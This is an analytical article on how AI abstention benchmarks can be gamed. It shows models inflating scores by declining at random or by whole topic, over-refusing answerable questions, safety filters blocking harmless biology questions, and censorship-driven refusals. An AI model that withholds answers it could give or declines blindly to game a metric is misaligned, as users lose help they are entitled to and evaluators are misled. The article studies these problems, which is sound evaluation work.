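### What balancing the two kinds repairs

Using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions makes F1 easier to inflate, since always abstaining then gives an F1 of 67%, compared with 47% on SelfAware. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses two such sets of mathematics problems, one with 284 of each kind and one with 300. Instead of F1, it reports two rates: the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and the share of answerable questions it got right. A model that declines everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which makes blind declining easy to see.

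Rates like these don't depend on the question mix. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, measures how often a model attempts the 700 answerable questions and how often it declines the 300 unanswerable ones. If a model declines questions at random, the two rates add up to about 100%, regardless of the mix or the share it declines. A sum clearly above 100% means that the model declines unanswerable questions at a higher rate than answerable ones.

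Combining the two rates into one score can again reward blind declining, or it can reward blind answering instead. *DeclineCraft* also ranks models with an F1 that treats an attempt as the positive prediction and adjusts for the unequal numbers of questions to answer and to decline. A model that always abstains scores 0 on this F1, but one that always answers scores 67%.

*Dr. No* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero, but one that declines some questions at random can still earn a score above zero. *RevisitQA* (2026), a video benchmark with a similar score, gives 26.8% as the best result random abstention can achieve. That figure is consistent with a model that has a one-in-three chance of guessing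 right when it answers.

A model that knows more can also gain more by declining at random. If it would get 90% of the answerable questions right, declining 49% of all questions at random raises its harmonic mean from 0 to about 47%. The harmonic mean therefore prevents a model from scoring well by declining everything, but still gives a large reward for declining about half the questions blindly. A model's score needs to be compared with that 47% as well as with zero.

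None of these adjustments changes what the labels mean. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out that SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, however much a model has learned about mountains. A balanced version of the dataset would still test whether models recognise a type of question, which they could do without any awareness of their own knowledge.

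### Ten questions out of a hundred

Even a small number of unanswerable questions can change which system scores highest. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared systems that answer questions by searching 245 Korean regional policy reports. Ten of the 100 questions couldn't be answered from the reports. A language model graded correctness from 0 to 2, and a clean refusal of an unanswerable question could earn full marks. Each system answered the whole set three times.

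The simplest system retrieves eight passages and writes an answer in one step. The table shows how far three other systems were ahead of it. The last column, calculated from the two differences, gives the share of unanswerable questions at which each system would tie with the simplest one.

| System | Lead on the 90 answerable questions | Lead on all 100 | Unanswerable share for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
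| Search with reranked results | +0.100 | −0.037 | 7% |
| Search with a knowledge graph | +0.093 | −0.010 | 9% |
| MARO, the full five-agent system | +0.141 | +0.060 | 17% |

Two systems' leads turn into deficits when the ten questions are included, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak because all four of their 95% intervals include zero. MARO's lead on the answerable questions is the only difference in the table whose interval excludes zero, and its interval includes zero once the ten questions are added.

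The refusals explain the change. In every run, the simplest system cleanly refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those cases, it had retrieved at least one passage with supporting evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues suspect the cause was an instruction in its prompt to reply that the material couldn't confirm an answer whenever the answer was missing. MARO never refused cleanly. It usually stated that the information was missing, then gave a figure for another year or a related service.

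The simplest system refused all ten unanswerable questions and about 20% of the 90 answerable ones, so it wasn't declining blindly. Refusing all 100 would have earned only about 0.2 out of 2, assuming no marks for refusing an answerable question. Full marks on the unanswerable questions made up for its unnecessary refusals, at least in comparison with the two intermediate systems. Khoeurn and colleagues didn't choose the 90:10 split to match how often policy researchers ask unanswerable questions. In an office where 5% of questions were unanswerable, all three of the more elaborate systems would have scored higher than the simplest one on these estimates, but none would have at 20%. They recommend reporting the results for answerable questions and for the full set separately.

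### Averaging by domain

The mix of subjects matters in the same way. Suppose a test has 900 questions from a subject in which a model is right 90% of the time, and 100 from a subject in which it is right 10% of the time. The model's net score across all 1,000 questions is +64, but the average of its net scores on the two subjects is 0. *Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026) averages scores from three abstention datasets this way, so that the largest, a set of mathematics problems, doesn't dominate.

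Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, do the same across six domains. They argue that easy domains, such as rivers and languages, would otherwise hide poor confidence estimates in hard ones, such as awards and administrative regions. The choice hardly affects accuracy here, because every domain has 2,000 questions. But it can greatly affect their main measure of confidence, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means the confidence is uninformative.

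Suppose a model is right on 90% of river questions and 10% of award questions. It gives every river answer the same high confidence and every award answer the same low confidence. Its AUROC is 50% within each domain, but 90% if the tester pools equal numbers of both, because most right answers are about rivers and most wrong ones are about awards. Wang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was more confident in the domains where it was more accurate, so pooling would probably have inflated its AUROC. They don't show a case where averaging by domain changed a ranking.

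Averaging scores by subject removes this inflation from AUROC, but it doesn't fix the break-even problem within each hard subject and can make it worse. In the example with 900 and 100 questions, a model that declined every question in the hard subject would raise its pooled net score by 8 points, from 64 to 72, but would raise its average by subject by 40 points.

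## Declining whole topics

Declining every question on a hard subject games abstention scores more effectively than declining at random, because most of the abstentions then fall on questions the model would have got wrong. This raises abstention precision as well as net score, so it can look like self-knowledge, even though the model may be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a topic.

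### Two models with identical scores

Suppose a test has 500 questions on topic A and 500 on topic B. If two models had to answer every question, both would get the same 400 right on A and the same 100 right on B.

Model 1 answers every question in topic A and declines every question in topic B. Model 2 answers or declines each question individually. In each topic, it declines 80% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right.

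| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net points | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, topic A | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Model 1, topic B | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2, topic A | 320 | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| Model 2, topic B | 80 | 80 | 340 | 0 | 20% |
| Either model, both topics | 400 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 20% |

The totals match, so every pooled score does too. Both models have an accuracy of 40%, a net score of +30 and a hallucination rate of 17%. They also tie on measures that use the withheld answers. Each model declined 400 of the 500 questions it would have got wrong and 100 of the 500 it knew, so abstention precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. Even a tester who made both models answer every question would see no difference without splitting the results by topic.

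Both models earn 300 net points in topic A and none in topic B, so splitting the net score by topic doesn't distinguish them either. They differ in their rate of over-abstention in topic B (100% against 20%) and their number of errors in topic A (100 against 20).

The models tie because they differ on only 320 questions. Model 1 answers 160 questions in A that Model 2 declines, and Model 2 answers 160 questions in B that Model 1 declines. Half of the answers in each group would be right, so swapping one group for the other doesn't change the total score. The score in each topic also stays the same, but only because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If a wrong answer lost two points, both models would still total 200 points, but Model 1 would have 200 in A and 0 in B, and Model 2 would have 280 in A and −80 in B.

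### Separating the topic from the question

One way to measure selectivity is the covariance between two yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the model declined it (*D*) and whether the model would have got it wrong (*W*). The covariance is the share of questions for which both are true, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated:

Cov(*D*, *W*) = P(*D* and *W*) − P(*D*) × P(*W*).

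For both models this is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If a model declined 500 of the 1,000 questions at random, it would avoid about 250 errors. These models avoided 400, which is 150 more, or 15% of the test.

The law of total covariance splits this figure into two parts. Declining and being wrong can go together because the model declines more in topics where it makes more errors. They can also go together inside a topic, because the model declines the questions there that it would get wrong. The total is exactly the sum of the two. With *T* for the topic and E for an average,

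Cov(*D*, *W*) = Cov(E[*D* | *T*], E[*W* | *T*]) + E[Cov(*D*, *W* | *T*)].

The between-topic part, before the plus sign, uses the averages for each topic in place of each question's own values. The within-topic part is the average of the covariances within each topic, with larger topics given more weight.

Model 1 declines none of A and all of B, and its would-be error rates there are 20% and 80%. Across the whole test, it declines half the questions and would get half wrong. Its between-topic part is therefore

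½ × (0 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15.

Its within-topic part is zero, because it treats all questions in a topic alike.

Model 2 declines 32% of A and 68% of B, so its between-topic part is

½ × (0.32 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.68 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.054.

In topic A, 80 of the 500 questions are ones the model declined and would have answered wrongly, so the covariance between declining and error is 0.16 − 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.096. In topic B, it is 0.64 − 0.68 × 0.8, which is also 0.096.

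| | Between topics | Within topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Model 2 | 0.054 | 0.096 | 0.150 |

The same split can be expressed in numbers of questions. If Model 2 declined 160 questions in topic A and 340 in topic B but picked them at random within each topic, it would avoid about 304 errors, 54 more than by declining 500 at random across the test. Picking the right questions within each topic avoids another 96 errors.

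It also shows where a gain in net score came from. Compared with answering everything, abstaining changes the net score by

100 × [P(*D*) × (2P(*W*) − 1) + 2 Cov(*D*, *W*)].

The term before the plus sign is the gain from blind declining, which is zero here because the models would get exactly half the questions wrong. All 30 points Model 1 gained therefore came from its choice of topic. Of Model 2's 30 points, 10.8 came from declining more in B and 19.2 from judging individual questions.

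The result depends on how finely the tester divides the topics. Model 2's figures in topic A could come from a model that answers all 340 questions on one subtopic and declines all 160 on another. If the tester labeled those subtopics, the whole within-topic part for A would become between-topic. AA-Omniscience, for example, has six domains but 42 topics, so a model could look selective within domains while declining by topic. A positive within-topic part proves only that the model used something finer than the tester's labels. Other experiments are needed to determine whether it used its own knowledge.

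### When declining a topic is reasonable

If a model can predict only its average accuracy in each topic, it should decline topic B, because answering all of B would lose 300 points and declining it would lose none. Model 1 gets the best net score possible with that information. People also often decline subjects they are bad at, which is a coarse form of self-knowledge.

The defence fails when the model has finer information than the topic and doesn't use it. Suppose again that a wrong answer loses two points. A model that decides by topic alone can score at most 200, by answering all of A. A model with Model 2's judgement could score 280 by answering only the 340 questions in A that it is confident about and declining everything else.

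Users lose something in both topics. Someone who asks only about B gets no answers from Model 1, though it would have got 100 right. Model 2 would give this person 80 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which helps only if they can check them. Someone who asks only about A gets 100 wrong answers from Model 1 with no warning. An answer from Model 1 in topic A is 80% likely to be right, the same as if the model never abstained, compared with 94% for Model 2.

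### Whether models can judge more finely than by topic

Most models do seem to have information about individual questions beyond their topic. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, with 250 from each of six subject groups. Each model stated an answer and its confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli calculated the AUROC of these confidence ratings within each group, where 50% means the ratings are uninformative.

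| Subject group | Mean AUROC, 33 models |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 75.0% |
| Factual recall | 70.3% |
| Social and moral | 69.7% |
| Humanities | 68.8% |
| Natural science | 66.2% |
| Formal reasoning | 65.5% |

On average, confidence was informative in all six groups, so there would be no good reason for a typical model here to treat all questions in a subject alike. The exception is Google's small Gemma 3 1B, whose AUROC was close to 50% in every group, with narrow margins of error. Declining by topic might be the best it could do with its stated confidence.

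Models can be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones even in subjects where they make many errors. Applied and professional questions, such as law and medicine, had the lowest mean accuracy (82.8%) but the highest AUROC. A developer who made a model decline its whole weakest subject could therefore be excluding the subject where the model is best at deciding which individual questions to decline.

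These averages can't be used as a guide to any one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 71.2% overall, but 88.9% on applied questions and 48.5% on natural science. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, but most gaps between subjects are small enough that they could be. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the six-subject profiles from the two halves had a median correlation of only 0.16, while the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87.

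The profiles are unreliable because an AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, and good models make few errors. The median combination of model and subject group had 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. The same shortage of errors makes it hard to measure within-topic covariance in a strong model. Cacioli therefore claims only an average pattern, in which applied questions rank first and formal reasoning and natural science rank last.

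The way a test asks for confidence also matters. Twenty of the models had taken a separate test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 76.9%. Across the 20 models, results on one test didn't predict results on the other. The questions also differed, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, even when a model withdraws nearly everything, its stated confidence may help distinguish its correct answers from its errors.

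It is less clear whether hallucinations depend on the topic. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. For the first three, the hallucination rate was the share of checkable claims that lacked support, so the figures aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 45% on legal cases and 84% on research questions without web search, and 33% and 30% with it. This suggests that much of the gap came from the difficulty of citing papers from memory. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning still had a gap with search, at 36% and 53%.

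Fan and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment with 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. In the arts and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure works and for invented ones. Models often declined the questions about invented works but gave wrong answers about the obscure ones. They concluded that hallucination "does not seem to be domain-dependent". They suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which makes the model more likely to guess, while an invented one leaves none.

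With 50 questions per category, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between subjects. Still, managing hallucination by topic, for example with a rule to decline questions about art, would treat obscure and invented works alike, although the models already handled one much better than the other.

### Topics that developers rule out

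Developers also train models to refuse certain topics whether or not the models know the answers. Developers rarely publish a complete list of these topics, so an outside tester may not know which abstentions come from policy. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) calls the search for such a list "refusal discovery" and presents a program that does it. The program gets a model to name sensitive subjects, tests whether the model refuses several requests about each, and uses the refused subjects to start further searches.

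They tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the program found 31 of these topics within 1,000 prompts, though the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, so the gain was small. The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that asking directly had missed.

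Models can give these refusals even when they know the answer. In one example from Rager and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but described the protests when they prompted it differently. A low hallucination rate on a history test might therefore be partly the result of censorship.

The same training can also teach a model both to refuse on policy grounds and to admit ignorance. Tulu's 36 topics include fraud and privacy, but also incomplete requests and "universal unknowns", meaning questions that nobody can answer. Even a tester who had the training data would struggle to sort that model's abstentions into safety refusals and admissions of ignorance.

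A fixed list of test questions can also miss refusals. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship and found none left on its own benchmark. Rager and colleagues still found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a compressed copy of the retrained model.

### Safety refusals in a knowledge test

Refusals can also come from a filter outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to screen each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they turned on a similar fallback.

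The filter acts before the model sees the question, so its decision can't reflect the model's judgement of its own answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of 120 harmless MMLU questions, found that refusals closely followed the subject. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about giraffes and natural selection. It also blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, and the results may change because Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time.

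If a model is equally accurate in every subject, counting such blocks as abstentions has the same effect on its scores as declining questions at random. Suppose it answers every question and gets 70% right, and a filter then blocks the biology questions, which make up 10% of the test. The model's net score falls from +40 to +36, but its hallucination rate improves from 100% to 73%.

Testers can instead count refusals as failures or let another model answer. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores for both methods. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered at least about 38% of the questions. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on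 this test, but lowered its score on the company's overall index by only 0.22 points, so the refusals were almost invisible in the overall score.

The problem continued with the next version, Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% with those tasks counted as failures. The lower score implies that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone, or 42%. The 22.90% describes what a user with the fallback gets, the 10.69% describes what a user without it gets, and the 42% describes how good the model is at tasks the filter lets through. The 42% may not hold for the other 195 tasks.

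LatchBio, a biology software company, also found that Fable 5.1's refusals "were not random". The model refused all of the company's long-horizon tasks and nearly all of its therapeutics and biosecurity tasks.

Some labels on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard indicate that a second model may have answered some of the questions. Jackson and colleagues' original board listed Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which names the second model. Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on Artificial Analysis' board, has the vaguer label "Default Fallback". Its net score therefore belongs to a combination of models, and the label doesn't show how many questions each one answered.

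For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) did publish the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered, which was 9%. Counting these as abstentions could have changed Fable 5's net score of 40 by at most nine points. Fable 5 led the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, by seven points. It would have lost that lead only if Opus 4.8 had got about 90% of those questions right, which is unlikely on a test this hard.

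### When chatbots stopped declining the news

News questions show what can happen when models stop declining a topic. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news and records whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it, or gives no answer. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last three rows below are calculated from its figures.

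| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it or gave no answer | 49% | 35% |
| Debunks minus false claims | +33 | +30 |

NewsGuard's headline was that false information had nearly doubled. Debunks also rose by 14 points, and the "fail rate" in its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which combines false claims and non-responses, fell by the same amount. A net score that treated debunks as correct answers would have barely changed. Whether the chatbots got worse depends almost entirely on how much credit a non-response deserves.

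The 31% probably included both questions the chatbots were trained to decline and questions they couldn't answer. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions on news and politics, as well as questions whose answers they didn't "know". NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to unreliable websites, a result it calls a "structural tradeoff".

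Comparing two single months can't establish that trade-off, because the results fluctuate a lot. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. In July, the chatbots repeated 20% of the false claims and declined 5%, so fewer non-responses didn't always mean many more falsehoods. The claims in the news also change from one audit to the next. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share of false claims at more than 28%. Without the non-response rate, that figure can't show whether the chatbots had become more accurate since August or had gone back to declining.

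The value of declining a question also depends on where the user turns next. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that the search engines it tested failed to challenge false narratives more often than the chatbots did. It counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. A chatbot that declines all news questions avoids repeating propaganda, but its users may turn to a source that does worse.

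## Giving up questions the model could have answered

Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and would answer the other 600 wrongly. If it declines 300 of the questions it knows, it still gives 600 wrong answers but only 100 correct ones. Its net score falls from −20 to −50, but its hallucination rate improves from 100% to 67%.

| What the model declines | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
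|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 100% | −20 |
| 300 questions it knows | 100 | 600 | 67% | −50 |
| 300 questions at random | 280 | 420 | 58% | −14 |
| 300 questions it would get wrong | 400 | 300 | 50% | +10 |

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so replacing one with "I don't know" makes the denominator larger and lowers the rate, even though the number of wrong answers stays the same. Jackson and colleagues describe the rate as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one, which fits only if models never decline a question they know. In effect, the formula counts every abstention as a success. Declining 300 questions the model would have answered correctly improves the rate by 33 points, while declining 300 it would have got wrong improves it by 50. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the best possible improvement without any judgement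 about which questions to decline.

Stronger models can gain even more this way. A model that gets 900 questions right and 100 wrong would cut its hallucination rate from 100% to 25% by declining 300 of the questions it knows.

### Correct answers lost per error avoided

A more useful figure is the ratio of correct answers lost to wrong answers avoided. In the table, declining at random loses 120 correct answers and avoids 180 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.67. Declining only questions the model would have answered correctly avoids no wrong answers, so the ratio is infinite.

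If a model would get a share *r* of the questions right when it has to answer, then declining at random gives up an expected *r* / (1 − *r*) correct answers for each wrong answer avoided. This exchange rate is 0.11 for a model that gets 10% right and 9 for a model that gets 90% right. A model is selective if its exchange rate is lower than it would be if it declined at random, or equivalently, if declining and being wrong have a positive covariance.

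Net score has a different break-even point. It rises whenever the exchange rate (correct answers lost per error avoided) is below 1, whatever the model's accuracy. A model that gets 10% of questions right improves its net score by losing one correct answer for every two errors avoided, even though declining at random would lose only one for every nine. If a model that gets 90% right loses three correct answers per error avoided, its net score falls, even though declining at random would lose nine.

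Showing that most abstentions fell on errors therefore doesn't establish that a model chose well which questions to decline. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method after which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set. When forced to answer in a separate run, the model got most of the declined questions wrong, and the paper concludes that it wasn't refusing arbitrarily. But PopQA is so hard for this model that random abstentions would also have fallen mostly on errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, 52% of its answers were wrong even among the 41% it seemed surest of.

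The exchange rate usually gets worse as a model declines more. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Jinyuan Zhang (2026) tested ways of adding abstention to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, and the model could always choose "none of the above". One method was a filter that estimates whether a question is answerable and replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" when the estimate falls below a threshold. Two other methods retrained the model. The last column is calculated from the published rates and counts only errors avoided on unanswerable questions.

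| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Lost per 100 errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | | |
| Filter, set to lose nothing in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, set to lose at most 0.5% in calibration | 74.1% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Filter, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 16 |
| Retraining with an image–text matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 12 |
| Ordinary training to refuse | 87.5% | 140 | 8 |

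Avoiding the first errors loses few correct answers because the filter starts with the questions that look least answerable. Moving from the 0.5% setting to the default threshold avoids about 915 more errors but loses 290 more correct answers, roughly 40 times the earlier loss per error avoided.

Comparing accuracy before and after training can hide how many correct answers a model lost. The model retrained with the matching signal lost 62 correct answers but also corrected 41 old errors, so its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points. Jinyuan Zhang therefore counts losses question by question.

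### One added example in a radiology test

A single example in the prompt can make a model withhold good answers. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so 154 of the questions had no answer in the reports. For each question, a model had to copy the passage that answered it or mark the question unanswerable.

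Sinha and McDonald scored answers by the word overlap (F1) between the model's passage and the physician's, which is different from abstention F1. A correct abstention scores 1. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one scores 0. Models with similar F1 can behave very differently. When given no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had nearly the same F1, 0.717 and 0.710, but Sonnet answered 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick answered 22.7%.

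They then put worked examples in the prompt, first two answerable questions and then an unanswerable one. The last example asked about gallbladder stones, and its report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder surgeons had already removed. Adding it had these effects, averaged over the 13 models:

| | Two answerable examples | With the unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
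| Unanswerable questions answered | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Answerable questions declined | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| F1 | 0.706 | 0.693 |

The whole drop came from changes in the models' decisions about whether to answer. On answerable questions that they answered both times, F1 hardly changed, so they had not become worse at finding the right passage.

The example caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The models' earlier answers to those questions had a mean F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions they still answered, and 76% of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5. After adjusting for differences between models, Sinha and McDonald estimated the gap at 0.035, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.084. The models may have withdrawn slightly weaker answers than they kept, but this isn't established because the interval includes zero.

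On the unanswerable questions, the example removed 73 false answers and added 18, a net reduction of 55. Sinha and McDonald report that the models lost about three good answers for each false answer removed, or nearly four after subtracting the 18 new false answers. Declining at random would have been worse. Before any examples, the models gave about 12 good answers for every false one, so they would have lost about 12 good answers per false answer avoided. The example helped the models tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it didn't detectably help them identify their weak answers to the answerable ones.

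Even that benefit was uneven, since LLaMA 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of the 55. False answers became less common in only seven models, while over-abstention rose in 12, so at least five models declined more answerable questions without giving fewer false answers.

In a second method, Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. With no examples in the prompt, this rule cut false answers by 4 percentage points and raised over-abstention by 1 point. It therefore withheld fewer than one answer to an answerable question for each false answer avoided, compared with about four for the added example. These counts include both good and poor answers. However, the rule requires running 13 models on every question.

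The study used one set of examples and reports from one institution, and no radiologist reviewed the answers. The unanswerable example was also the third one, so its effect may come partly from adding a third example of any kind.

### An extra option called "Unknown"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, made an even smaller change, adding "Unknown" to the list of possible answers. They tested models on FLD, a set of artificial logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Although every puzzle in the sample had a true-or-false answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%.

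The same "Unknown" option hardly lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. None of the three models lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU or 0.8 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because on LogiQA, a multiple-choice logic test, the models got only 51% to 73% right without the option but chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time when it was offered.

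The exchange rates for FLD, calculated from the published figures, make the abstentions look less arbitrary than the drop in accuracy suggests.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Expected from random declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 21.6% → 4.6% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 23.5% → 7.3% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
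| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 38.1% → 7.4% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

DeepSeek and Gemini did much better than chance, and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better. All three still gave up more correct answers than wrong ones, so their net scores fell.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and reran the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as proof that the models could have answered. But the questions were true-or-false, so a model that solved about a third of them and guessed the rest, getting half of those right, would also score about 66%. On this reading, the models could have solved roughly one in three of the questions they declined and would have had to guess on the others.

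In 40.6% of these abstentions, the model's written reasoning reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". This figure is rough because the program used to evaluate the reasoning often misjudged it, even when "Unknown" was not an option.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. They conclude that the extra option itself triggers the behaviour and that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstention. In its reasoning, one model settled on "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests a different explanation. A model that is unsure may use the one option left over. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on puzzles where it was the correct answer, so they weren't picking it blindly.

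In either case, a benchmark that offers "Unknown" as an option can lead a model to abstain on problems it would otherwise solve, and a score that rewards abstention would count this as caution.

### Pushing a model towards "I don't know"

Whereas these experiments changed the prompt, others change the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In activation steering, researchers subtract the average activations on one kind of question from the average on another. The difference is a direction, and they add a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs.

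Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for one direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: missing information, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. They then steered three small models along it on answerable questions that the models had previously attempted. The steered models expressed inability or uncertainty on 78% to 100% of questions from the three original datasets and on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a fourth. Steering equally hard in a random direction never raised the rate above 13%. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that history recorded no such person.

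Qwen often expressed doubt but still attempted an answer, so not every case was a full abstention. Lim and colleagues didn't check whether the original answers were right, so their results can't show how many correct answers were lost for each wrong answer avoided. But abstaining on about 90% of answerable trivia questions leaves little room to be selective about which ones to decline.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered the same three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, with a push five to six and a half times smaller relative to the size of the activations. They divided wrong answers into uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, and confident errors, which it repeated in at least four. The table shows by how many percentage points abstention rose in each group.

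| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Gemma lost only five of its 644 correct answers while avoiding about 70 errors in the two groups, or 0.07 correct answers lost for each error avoided. Declining at random would have lost up to 0.7 for each error avoided.

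The two experiments suggest that models have something like a general reluctance to answer, which a single intervention can raise across many kinds of questions. A small increase makes models withhold answers they were already unsure of, and a large one makes them withhold confident answers too. Models still give most of their confident wrong answers after a small increase, so this kind of caution does little to prevent the mistakes users are least likely to suspect.

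The selectivity also doesn't have to mean that the models recognize their errors. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, even random directions moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, though by much less. Their "unknown" direction came mostly from questions that the models already declined, so it may capture declining more than a lack of knowledge.

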